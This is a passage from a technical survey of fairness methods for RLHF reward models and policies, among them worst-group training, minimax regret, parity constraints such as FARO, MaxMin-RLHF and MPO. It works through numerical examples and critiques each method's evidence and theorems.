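The worst loss has fallen by almost half and the gap between the groups has vanished, so the model has improved by either measure of accuracy fairness. However, its loss of 0.693 is no better than a coin toss. Its prediction of 0.5 means that the two responses have equal reward, so it no longer provides any information about either group's preferences.

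Equal rewards also mean that training the policy leaves the relative probabilities of the two responses unchanged. If the starting model gave each response half the time, each group would get its preferred response half the time, which some people would call a fair lottery. If it gave the first response 95% of the time, the trained policy would too, and the minority would be no better served than before.

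Partial versions of the method have the same trade-off. Ramesh and colleagues propose minimising a blend of the average loss, with weight 1 − χ, and the worst-group loss, with weight χ. If the average uses the groups' data shares, the prediction q in this example is 0.74 − 0.64χ until it reaches 0.5, and it stays there for any χ above 0.375. At χ = 0.2, it is 0.61. Any change in q between 0.1 and 0.9 helps one group at the other's expense, and χ only determines where q falls in that range. Telling the model the user's group removes the trade-off, since it can then predict 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for the other, at a loss of 0.325 for each.

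With more than two responses, worst-group training can lead a pooled model to favor a compromise rather than be indifferent. Suppose all the utilities in the running example are multiplied by 5, which makes the groups' choices more consistent. A is then worth 5 to the majority and 0 to the minority, B is worth 0 to the majority and 5 to the minority, and C is worth 3 to each. Suppose also that all three pairs appear equally often. Because the two groups mirror each other, worst-group training gives them equal weight and gives A and B the same score. Between A and C, 88% of the majority choose A but only 5% of the minority do. The equal-weight average is 46%, which puts C ahead of A by log(0.536 / 0.464), or 0.14. C leads B by the same margin. Ordinary training with shares of 80% and 20% would instead rank A first, 0.68 ahead of C.

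A policy trained without a KL penalty on these worst-group scores would always give C, which is the maximin outcome for the true utilities. But C scores only slightly higher than the other responses. Each group's loss is 0.691, barely below the 0.693 that results from predicting 50% for every comparison. With a KL penalty, if the three responses start out equally likely, the policy gives C 37% of the time at β = 1 and 68% at β = 0.1.

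C wins because equal weights make it the best response on average, with 3 against 2.5 for A or B. This has little to do with protecting the worst-off group. If C had been worth 2 to each group instead of 3, the same training would have ranked it last, by the same 0.14, even though it would still be the only response that gives both groups something. Worst-group training corrected the imbalance between the groups' shares of the data, which happened to be enough to make C win in this example.

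### High loss does not mean high stakes

Worst-group training gives weight to the group with the highest loss, which may be the group that cares least. Suppose one group chooses the first response 55% of the time, so its members are nearly indifferent, while the other group chooses it only 5% of the time. The worst-group solution does not depend on the groups' shares of the data. It is again the point where the two losses are equal, which is q = 0.5, with a loss of 0.693 for each group.

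At that point the reward model predicts the nearly indifferent group almost as well as any model could, because that group's loss can't go below 0.688. The other group's loss could be as low as 0.199. The game's equilibrium puts 90% of the weight on the nearly indifferent group, since 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The reward model treats the two responses as equally good, although one group strongly prefers the second and the other is nearly indifferent.

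The remedy is to subtract each group's unavoidable loss before comparing groups. What remains is the excess loss, or regret:

minimise over r: max_g (L_g(r) − min over r′ of L_g(r′))

In the example, the two excess losses are equal at q = 0.273, where each is 0.169. The nearly indifferent group's weight drops from 90% to 45%, and the model now scores the second response almost one point above the first. The correction adjusts for unequal noise but not for opposed tastes, so it doesn't change the 90%-and-10% case, where both groups have the same unavoidable loss of 0.325 and the solution stays at 0.5.

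*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) introduced this criterion for machine learning in general. In its simplest example, one source of data always produces 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 with equal chance. A single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, has to serve both sources, and the loss is the squared error. The noisy source's loss is at least 0.25 whatever the estimate, and it is the larger loss for both candidates. Worst-case training therefore picks 0.6, which lowers the noisy source's loss from 0.29 to 0.26 but raises the predictable source's loss from 0.04 to 0.25. Minimising the worst regret picks 0.3, which makes the largest regret 0.03 instead of 0.21.

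Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where the plain worst-group rule does arguably better. Model X has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and model Y has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. A third model has a loss of 0 on the first group and 1 on the second. The third model sets the first group's unavoidable loss at 0, so that group's regret is slightly larger under Y than under X. The regret rule therefore chooses X, even though this barely reduces the first group's loss and raises the second group's by 0.5. They suggest such cases may arise from overfitting. This is a practical worry for preference data because a developer has to estimate a small group's unavoidable loss by fitting a model to a few comparisons. If that model overfits, the unavoidable loss looks too low and the group receives too much weight.

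The regret rule's statistical guarantees also depend on group size. Agarwal and Zhang show that the gap between the fitted model and the best one shrinks in proportion to B/√n, where n is the number of examples and B bounds how much more common any example can be in one group than in the pooled data. If a group supplies a fifth of the comparisons and shares none with the other groups, B is 5.

*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) develops faster algorithms for the same objective and stresses that sensitivity to noise is especially dangerous when the groups differ greatly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to RLHF. It minimises worst-case regret when choosing the policy, but the worst case ranges over possible errors in the reward model, not over groups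 of annotators.

Excess loss is a better guide to stakes than raw loss, but it is still calculated only from choices. If a group chooses one response 55% of the time, its members may hardly care which response they get, or 55% may strongly want that response while 45% strongly want the other. The unavoidable loss is the same in both cases, so subtracting it treats both groups as indifferent.

### Helping one group without harming another

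Reweighting usually improves accuracy for one group by reducing it for another. Ramesh and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, which can lower performance for the average group or the best-performing one. Later work tries to avoid this tradeoff. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), for example, learns traits that the groups have in common, which improves reward estimates for a group with little data. It reports better results than MaxMin-RLHF in almost all of its experiments.

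In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) set a stricter goal, which they call Pareto fairness. A change to the reward model counts as an improvement only if it makes predictions better for at least one group and worse for none. They define each group's "utility" as the negative of its prediction loss, so their aim is accuracy fairness.

The method starts from the premise that personalised reward models, which take a user's history as input, still predict users with rare preferences less well. It first trains a model on everyone's comparisons and uses it as the majority's specialist. It then continues training a copy of that model on each minority's data to get a specialist for each minority. Finally, it trains one student model, which learns from both the recorded choice in each comparison and the reward margin that the specialist for that user's group assigns to the pair. Training needs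 group labels, but the finished model does not, because it relies on the user's identifier and past choices.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks. In PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In DSP, it consisted of three preference types held by 5% of users each. The figures are percentages of comparisons predicted correctly:

| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
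|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised model | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

Most of the minority's gain on DSP came from personalisation alone, before any fairness method was applied. Compared with the personalised model, PAFO scored about five points higher for the minority on each benchmark and slightly higher for the majority. Reweighting lowered the DSP majority's score by two points. On PersonalLLM, the minority's specialist model scored a further 12 points above the single model. Zhao and colleagues did not compare PAFO with worst-group training, so the table does not show which is better.

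Such improvements are possible only if the model can distinguish between users or has not yet made full use of its data. In the 90%-and-10% example, every prediction between 0.1 and 0.9 is already Pareto-fair, so no training method can help one group without hurting the other. Both 0.74 and 0.5 fall in this range, so the Pareto criterion gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### Choosing whose labels to buy

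A developer can also act before training by choosing whose preferences to collect. Human labels are expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to predict how a person with a given profile would choose. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask which predictions to replace with human labels when the budget is too small to replace them all.

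They define person i's supervision utility, U_i, as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person in the training data. A human label has zero error. They then maximise

J = Σ w_i · (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ

with a logarithm in place of the power when ρ = 0. This is the alpha-fair family with α = 1 − ρ and a small constant ε added to each utility. At ρ = 1 the developer maximises average label quality, and lower values favour people whose labels are poor. The weights w_i let an application give priority to a chosen group for other reasons.

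Nobody knows in advance which guesses are wrong, so the method averages predictions from several stronger language models and uses the result as a stand-in for the person's true preference. If the original guess is p and the stand-in is μ, the expected squared error is μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p². The algorithm repeatedly collects the label that raises estimated welfare most and updates that person's utility, until the budget runs out. The value of a label is roughly this expected error times w_i times (U_i + ε)^(ρ−1). With the main experiments' settings of ε = 0.5 and ρ = −5, removing the same error adds about 1.58 times as much estimated welfare for a person whose utility is 0.77 as for one whose utility is 0.87. Ding and colleagues prove that choosing labels one at a time in this way gives the best possible set for the estimated objective.

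The main experiments used synthetic personas from four regions and a budget for 20% of the labels. For the African personas, average supervision utility was 81.9% with no human labels, 85.5% with randomly chosen ones and 90.4% with the welfare-based method at ρ = 1. For the worst-represented tenth, the figures were 77.1%, 81.8% and 87.5%. Most of the benefit came from finding the wrong guesses, and little came from inequality aversion. With equal weights, moving from ρ = 1 to ρ = −5 raised the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four regions. Inequality aversion mattered more when a randomly chosen target group had double weight, because it recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points that the worst-represented tenth had lost to that priority.

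The welfare settings had even less effect after training. Ding and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the resulting data and measured how well the policies predicted choices on new comparisons. In the two regions where they varied the settings, each measure of predictive utility changed by at most 0.13 points, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points.

Despite its welfare function, this is still accuracy fairness, because utility here means that the training labels record a person's preferences correctly. In the running example with exact predictions, everyone would have a supervision utility of 1, yet the utilitarian policy would still leave the minority with nothing. A maximin rule over supervision utility guards against poor labels, but the rule would have to be applied to group utility to guard against unwelcome responses.

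Ding and colleagues came closer to measuring outcomes by having thirteen raters rank responses from four policies by how well they suited a given persona, over 96 selected cases. The raters did not know which method had produced which response. The welfare-based method had an average rank of 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for a policy trained on all the true labels. However, the fully labelled policy came first in 38% of cases and the welfare-based method in 27%. The raters were judging on behalf of written profiles, and each response addressed a single persona, so no response had to suit more than one person.

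## Parity tests for reward models and whether parity reaches the policy

Worst-group training lowers the largest group loss. Much of the other work on fair reward models aims instead at parity, which means making some quantity equal across groups. Authors disagree about which quantity that should be:

| Kind of parity | What a developer compares | What can still happen at a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|
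| Accuracy parity | How often the model predicts each group's choices | The policy serves one group and not another |
| Score parity | The average score of texts linked to each group | The model gives every text the same score and predicts nothing |
| Treatment parity | Scores when a prompt names people of different groups | The model ignores what users themselves prefer |
| Evenness across data points | The spread of rewards over training examples | One group supplies all the examples |

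Only accuracy parity matches accuracy fairness, and none of the four measures group utility. Treatment parity concerns the people a prompt mentions, who may not be the people using the assistant, since anyone can ask about a female engineer. Evenness across data points comes from *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which treats reward as a resource to allocate, much as network engineers treated bandwidth. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classes that work as general language modelling, not demographic fairness. A measure of evenness does not use group membership, so it would not change if majority and minority annotators swapped all their comparisons.

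### Average scores in eight academic fields

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested score parity in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They argue that different groups ask different questions, so swapping "he" for "she" in one prompt misses much of the possible unfairness. They needed texts of comparable quality from distinct groups, so they took 2,000 arXiv papers from each of eight fields, from physics to economics, and treated the fields as occupational groups. Each prompt asked for an abstract to match a paper's title, the response was the real abstract, and eight reward models scored each pair. They define a fair model as one that gives every field the same average score.

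None of the models did. The F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them, is about 1 when fields do not differ. It ranged from 70 to 518. In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly. But with 16,000 texts, even modest differences are significant. At that sample size, an F of 70 means that the field accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores, and an F of 518 means about 18%.

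Song and colleagues also divided the largest difference between fields by the overall average score. The top two models on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, had the smallest ratios, 12% and 10%, and the paper concludes that better reward models are fairer. But this ratio depends on where the scale's zero lies. For example, if two fields average 1 and 3 and the overall mean is 2, the ratio is 100%, but adding 8 to every score lowers it to 20%. One model got −112% because its average score was negative. The F-statistic does not change when every score rises by the same amount, and by that measure the leaderboard's top model was the second worst of the eight.

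The test does not measure accuracy, because it includes no human judgments of which of two abstracts is better. A model could rank every pair of economics abstracts exactly as economists would and still fail. The test also does not measure outcomes, because policy training depends only on how scores differ between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on economics prompts would widen the gap between fields but leave the trained policy unchanged. The definition also assumes that the abstracts are equally good in all eight fields, which is plausible because experts wrote them but has not been established.

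The reward models did tend to favour the same fields. Five of the other seven had average scores that correlated above 0.8 with those of the leaderboard's top model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) similarly reports that reward models differ in how closely they match social groups' views, but that the groups they match better are consistent across models. Averaging several reward models would probably not remove a skew they share.

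### Agreement with demographic groups

Li and colleagues measured accuracy parity directly, using PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and rated responses from 21 language models. They converted the ratings into pairs and calculated how often each of nine reward models ordered a pair as the participant had. The gap is the agreement rate of the best-matched group minus that of the worst-matched. These are the results for six of the nine attributes they studied:

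| Attribute | Smallest gap in any model (points) | Largest gap in any model (points) | Models with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 of 9 |

The gaps for religion are the least trustworthy. The data include 711 non-religious participants but only five Hindus and three Sikhs, so the gap between the best and worst of the ten groups partly reflects noise in the smallest ones. One model had a gap of 10.1 points for religion with a p-value of 0.22. The tests also use pairs of responses, many from the same person, so they probably overstate the evidence. The results for ethnicity and location rest on larger groups and hold in nearly every model. Part of those gaps may still reflect disagreement within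 groups, which no reward model can fix.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents cases in which rewriting two responses in African American Language reverses a reward model's ranking of them, often in favour of the harmful or unhelpful one.

In a second test, Li and colleagues prompted language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions, for example whether to legalise internet gambling, as a member of each group. The average reward was −6.33 for non-religious answers, −6.94 for Christian ones and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. The questions were the same for every group, so these gaps could reach a policy, provided the prompt shown to the reward model did not name the group. If a non-religious and a Christian answer were equally likely before training and their rewards differed by the average gap of 0.61, a policy trained with β = 1 would give the non-religious one 65% of the time. But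 these answers express a language model's impression of each group, so a Buddhist user may be content with an assistant that rarely gives the answers the model attributes to Buddhists.

As a check, they scored civic statements from several countries, using a second dataset, CIVICS. Average scores ranged from 0.65 for Australia to 2.24 for Italy, which they read as confirming a regional skew. The two rankings do not agree well. Canada had the second-lowest average in CIVICS, while role-played answers from Northern America outside the United States had scored second highest of ten locations.

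Their repair method, FaRM, takes pairs of role-played answers that the reward model scores differently and continues training to minimise

(1 − λ) · (average squared difference between the two rewards) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ are the model's parameters and θ₀ their original values. At λ = 0, a model that gives every response the same reward is a perfect solution. At λ = 1, nothing changes. For two reward models, the agreement gap, averaged over attributes, fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points and from 5.5 to 3.1. Their average scores on four standard tests of reward-model quality fell by 4.6 and 8.6 points. Li and colleagues say that agreement rose for poorly matched groups and may have fallen slightly for others, but they publish only the gap, so the split between the two is unknown. They also leave open whether fairer reward models produce fairer policies.

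### Parity as a constraint on training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, claim to answer that question. Their method, FARO, constrains the reward model while fitting it. Let m_g be the average probability that the reward model gives to the response the annotator chose, over group g's comparisons. FARO can impose any of three constraints, each up to a tolerance:

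- **Demographic parity:** m_g is the same for every group.
- **Equalized odds:** m_g is the same for every group among pairs the model ranks correctly, and again among pairs it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** m_g is the same for every group among people who share some permitted attribute, such as age.

FARO's constraints take their names from research on classifiers, where the names mean something else. Demographic parity normally ignores whether decisions are right, but here it is a graded form of accuracy parity. Equalized odds here compares pairs on which the model did equally well, instead of people with the same need, so it can hold despite large accuracy gaps. Suppose the model ranks 90% of one group's pairs correctly and 60% of another's, and in both groups it gives the chosen response an average probability of 0.8 when right and 0.3 when wrong. Equalized odds holds exactly,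 although m_g is 0.75 for the first group and 0.60 for the second. The counterfactual constraint does not test how the score changes when a person's group is changed.

Training solves

minimise over r: (maximum over λ ≥ 0 of L(r) + Σ λ_c · V_c(r))

where L is the ordinary log-loss, V_c measures how far the model breaks constraint c, and λ_c is the penalty for breaking it. The algorithm fits the reward model with the penalties fixed, raises the penalties on constraints that the model still breaks, lowers the others, and repeats. To save computation, it compares each group only with one reference group. Ten groups then need 9 comparisons instead of 45, but two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference can differ by 0.04. Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation shrinks as the number of rounds and the size of the smallest group grow. The proof relies on convexity, which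 neural reward models lack.

A parity constraint, unlike worst-group training, can make predictions worse for every group. Suppose two groups of equal size, G and H, each have their own prompt and pair of responses. In G, 70% of members prefer one response, and in H, 90% do. An exact reward model predicts 70% and 90%. The average probability it assigns to the chosen response is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 in G and 0.82 in H. It therefore violates demographic parity by 0.24, solely because H's members agree with one another more. The best-fitting model that satisfies the constraint exactly predicts 79% for G and 65% for H, which makes both averages 0.62. Both predictions are now wrong, and the predicted preference is stronger in G than in H, the reverse of the true order.

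### Results on BBQ and HolisticBias

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM from three small language models and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In BBQ's ambiguous questions the context does not settle which of two people the answer should name, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score measures how far wrong answers follow the stereotype:

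| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case. Accuracy on these questions rose by 2 to 4 points for Phi-3-Mini and never fell by more than 1.3 points for the other models. The second test used HolisticBias, whose prompts mention a wide range of identities. The language model wrote ten responses, the reward model picked one, and a separate classifier rated its toxicity relative to a response sampled directly. For Gemma, this toxicity ratio was 0.71 in the baseline and between 0.19 and 0.46 with FARO. For the other two models, it fell by at most 0.08.

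The baseline was the original language model rather than an ordinary reward model fitted to the same data, so the results do not separate the effect of the constraints from the effect of training on PRISM. The groups also changed between training and testing, from groups of PRISM annotators to groups of people described in BBQ and HolisticBias prompts. In both tests, the reward model only scored or reranked answers. Choi and colleagues report results for a range of β but describe no run in which they trained a policy with reinforcement learning.

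### Does parity transfer to the policy?

Their case for transfer therefore rests on a theorem. It compares two policies trained from the same starting model with the same β, one on an ordinary reward model and one on a FARO reward model:

Δ(π_fair) ≤ Δ(π_plain) + ε

Here Δ is the policy's fairness violation and ε is the violation that remains in the reward model after FARO's training. The appendix describes Δ only as the maximum disparity between groups, calculated from unspecified "group-specific events". The definition does not mention how satisfied a group is.

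The proof does not support its conclusion that a smaller violation in the reward model gives a smaller disparity in the policy. It starts from the exact solution for the best policy, under which a larger reward gap between two responses to the same prompt shifts the odds further towards the better-scored one. But this result is about responses within a prompt, while Δ is a comparison between groups, and the starting model's behaviour may differ between the groups' prompts.

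Groups G and H provide a counterexample. Let Δ be the difference between the groups in how often the policy gives the response that most members prefer. Set β = 1, and suppose the starting model gives that response 50% of the time on G's prompt and 20% on H's.

| Reward model | Violation in the reward model | G gets its preferred response | H gets its preferred response | Δ of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
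| Exact | 0.24 | 70% | 69% | 0.01 |
| Constrained to parity | 0 | 79% | 31% | 0.48 |

With the exact reward model, H's stronger preference makes up for its worse start. Under the parity constraint it no longer does, and the disparity rises from 1 point to 48. If the starting model had given the preferred response half the time on both prompts, the constraint would have lowered the disparity from 20 points to 15, and the theorem's conclusion would have held. The theorem therefore needs at least one more condition on the starting model.

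Choi and colleagues also bound how much training can worsen fairness: Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π₀) + √(2 · KL(π ‖ π₀)). This bound holds for any reward model, so it gives no reason to prefer a fair one. Once the divergence exceeds 0.5, the bound is above 1, the maximum possible disparity.

### What reinforcement learning passes on

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, did train policies by reinforcement learning, though to study treatment parity. They built about 2,600 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or as female or male. By their labelling rules, the answer should not depend on race or gender in about 1,700 of these pairs. For those pairs, they had a widely used reward model score identical responses to both prompts. On average, it scored a response 0.24 points higher when the prompt described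 someone as white rather than black, and 0.24 points higher when the prompt described someone as male rather than female.

Most of this difference never reaches the policy. Demir and colleagues split it into a constant, which raises the scores of all responses to a white or male prompt equally, and a bonus for responses that the language model had written for that particular prompt. Their training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so the constant of 0.24 cancels, although an audit of average scores would mostly measure this constant. The bonus is smaller, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, but it varies between responses to the same prompt, so training rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to race and gender.

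The starting model had been fine-tuned on conversations that mention no people. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made its responses more helpful but widened racial and gender gaps in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Language-model judges also rated its responses as less consistent in substance and tone. The judges agreed only moderately well, so single ratings are noisy, but ratings fell on all four criteria. On BBQ, however, every training run, including the ordinary one, ended with a lower bias score on ambiguous questions than the starting model. Differences in treatment can therefore grow while BBQ scores fall, and lower BBQ scores are the main evidence for FARO.

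The most successful remedy compared answers under a single prompt. It took the responses to the male prompt, swapped the gendered words, and scored them under the female prompt alongside the responses written for that prompt. It then penalised any difference between the two average scores, and did the same in the other direction. The gaps still grew, but more slowly.

### Perfect parity with unequal satisfaction

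Even a corrected transfer theorem would not settle how well the policy satisfies each group. In the running example with exact reward models and the utilitarian rule, the average probability for the chosen response is 0.556 in both groups, so FARO's demographic-parity constraint already holds and its penalties stay at zero. The constrained reward models are therefore the same as the exact ones, which makes the two policies in the theorem identical and the inequality trivially true. The majority still gets a utility of 1 and the minority gets 0.

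Whether Δ would reflect this depends on which events' probabilities it compares. If the event is that the policy gives A, the disparity is zero, because a shared policy gives A with the same probability for everyone. If the event is that the policy gives the group's favourite response, the disparity is 1, the maximum, and constraining the reward model has not reduced it.

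## Choosing a policy by an inequality-averse welfare function

If every group's reward model is exact and the utilitarian rule still leaves the minority with nothing, the developer has to change what the policy maximises. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) replaces the average over groups with the utility of the worst-off group. Later methods soften this rule or reduce the computation it requires.

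### Training for whichever group is worst off

MaxMin-RLHF has five steps:

1. Sort the annotators into clusters and fit one reward model to each, by expectation-maximisation. A developer who already knows the groups can skip the sorting.
2. Let the current policy answer a batch of prompts, and calculate each group's average reward for the answers.
3. Find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one step can move the policy.
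5. Return to step 2.

Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that step 1 alone does not align a single policy with every group. Steps 2 to 5 determine whose reward the policy serves.

The running example shows why training for one group at a time can end in a compromise. Suppose the policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, so that each group's utility is 0.533. A simplified update raises the responses that the chosen group values above its current average and lowers the others, in proportion to the difference. An update for the majority raises A by 0.467 and C by 0.067, and lowers B by 0.533. An update for the minority does the same with A and B swapped. After one of each, A and B are both down by 0.067 and C is up by 0.133. As the updates alternate, the policy moves towards always giving C, which is the maximin outcome.

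If C were worth only 0.4 to each group, it would be below both groups' averages, and every update would lower its probability. The policy would end up giving A and B about half the time each, for a utility of 0.5 per group. This is again the maximin outcome, since always giving C would yield only 0.4.

### An impossibility theorem about pooled rewards

Chakraborty and colleagues support their method with a theorem about what a single reward model cannot do. They define a group's alignment gap as the amount by which the pooled policy falls short of the group's own best policy, measured by the group's own reward with the KL penalty included. The theorem states that this gap is at least a positive constant times

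ε · (1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other groups. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. For the choice between A and B, the majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority 27%, so ε is 0.46. The product ε · (1 − η) is then 0.37 for the minority and 0.09 for the majority, so the guaranteed gap is four times as large for the minority.

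The proof starts from the fact that the pooled model averages, so its parameters differ from those that would fit the group. A policy optimal for the wrong reward then loses value under the correct reward.

The theorem therefore concerns a mismatch between the pooled reward and the group's reward. It does not apply when the developer has a correct reward model for each group, so it does not explain why the utilitarian rule gives the minority nothing in the central case. Maximin does not close the gap either, because both groups still get less than they would under their own best policies.

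### Win rates for simulated groups

The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Training with one pooled reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. Each group was indifferent to the other's criterion, so a short, positive review would satisfy both groups. The experiment shows that pooling can leave a minority's preference unmet, but it includes no conflict between the groups that would have to be resolved with a welfare function.

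The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with contrasting tastes. On 50 test prompts, GPT-4, which had also played the annotators, judged from each group's point of view whether the trained model's answer was better than the original model's. These are the results for the first pair, in percent, with the pooled reward model's accuracy beside the outcomes:

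| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.00 | 51.97 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.78 | 44.00 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.81 | 48.00 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.11 | 45.08 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.50 | 60.00 |

At a ratio of 1:1, the pooled model predicted the second group slightly better than the first, yet the pooled policy served the second group slightly worse. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups. It also beat the 1:1 baseline for both groups in the other two pairs, by between 0.8 and 2.9 points. Improvement for both groups suggests that pooling lost useful information, as one would expect when opposed choices cancel in the reward model and leave little signal for training the policy.

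These differences are small for a test with 50 prompts, where the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about seven percentage points. The published tables have no error bars. Neither the gap between 56 and 52 nor the rise from 52 to 60 is clear evidence by itself. The comparison with the 10:1 baseline looks stronger, since the minority's win rate was about 45% in all three pairs under pooling and between 55% and 60% under MaxMin-RLHF. However, the MaxMin-RLHF runs appear to have used equal numbers of users from each group, so part of that difference may come from the data rather than the welfare function. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeats the film-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20% and finds that MaxMin-RLHF approaches parity only when the minority is about 20%, because a smaller group's reward model is too inaccurate.

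### Minimum of the averages or average of the minimums

MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over many answers and then takes the minimum. A simpler procedure combines the groups' rewards for every single response and trains the policy on the result as if it were an ordinary reward. Park and colleagues introduced a family of rules for this in 2024, which Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, set out as follows:

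Agg(r) = (1/κ) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(κ · r_i) ), for κ ≠ 0

Here r_i is person i's reward for the response, and κ = 0 gives the plain average. Park and colleagues write κ as α, but it runs in the opposite direction from the α in alpha-fairness. Large negative values of κ give the minimum reward, and large positive values give the maximum.

The family has several properties that social choice theorists ask for. Raising anyone's reward raises the result, and it does not matter who holds which reward. Adding the same constant to everyone's reward never changes which response wins, whereas under alpha-fairness this is true of multiplying everyone's reward by the same positive constant. By the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, should not lower the result. The family satisfies this principle only when κ is zero or negative,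 because inequality raises the result when κ is positive. Park and colleagues tried five fixed values of κ, from minus infinity to plus infinity, on text summarisation.

In the running example, with 80% of people in the majority, A scores 0.70 at κ = −1 and 0.59 at κ = −2, while C scores 0.60 at every κ. The policy therefore switches from always giving A to always giving C at about κ = −1.9. It never mixes the two, because each response has a fixed score for a given κ and the policy picks the highest. With alpha-fairness on group averages, the policy instead passes through mixtures as inequality aversion increases.

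Combining rewards response by response can leave every group worse off. Suppose again that C is worth 0.4 to each group. A and B are each worth 0 to one of the groups, so a policy that maximises the minimum for each response always gives C, and each group gets 0.4. A policy that maximises the lower of the two group averages gives A half the time and B half the time, and each group gets 0.5. The second policy suits an assistant whose users ask many questions, so that good answers can make up for bad ones. The response-by-response minimum is more suitable where a single bad answer does lasting harm.

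### Combining finished policies

MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and a run of reinforcement learning, which is expensive and often unstable. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start instead from policies that developers have already trained, one for each objective, and combine them. They show that the policy which solves their version of the maximin problem has the form

π(y | x) is proportional to π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · π₂(y | x)^λ₂ · …

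where π₁, π₂ and so on are the single-objective policies and the weights λ add up to 1. The result is a weighted geometric mean.

The derivation first uses a minimax theorem to show that the best worst-case value over policies equals the minimum, over all weights, of the best weighted average of rewards. For given weights, the best policy is exactly the starting model times the exponential of the weighted reward divided by β. Each single-objective policy has the same form with its own reward, so the best policy can be written as the product above.

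In the running example with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the three responses equally often, the majority's own policy gives A 98% of the time and the minority's gives B 98% of the time. By symmetry, the weights are one half each. The geometric mean of the two policies gives C 58% of the time and A and B 21% each, so each group's utility is 0.56. Tossing a coin to decide which policy answers would give A and B 49% of the time each, and each group's utility would be only 0.50. The geometric mean favours the compromise, C, because multiplying probabilities penalises any response that one of the policies would almost never give.

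When the weights are not obvious, an algorithm finds them without training the policies further. It starts with equal weights, samples responses from the starting model, and estimates how well the current mixture satisfies each objective. It then lowers the weights of the objectives that the mixture satisfies well, which raises the others, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the error falls as the inverse square root of the number of steps, down to a floor that depends on how many responses the algorithm samples per prompt.

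MPO also normalises the rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that if one objective's reward is lower than the others' for every response, a maximin policy will optimise that objective almost exclusively. The MPO paper reports that Zhong and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 by subtracting each reward's lowest value. MPO instead subtracts from each reward the KL-penalised value that the best policy for that objective alone would reach.

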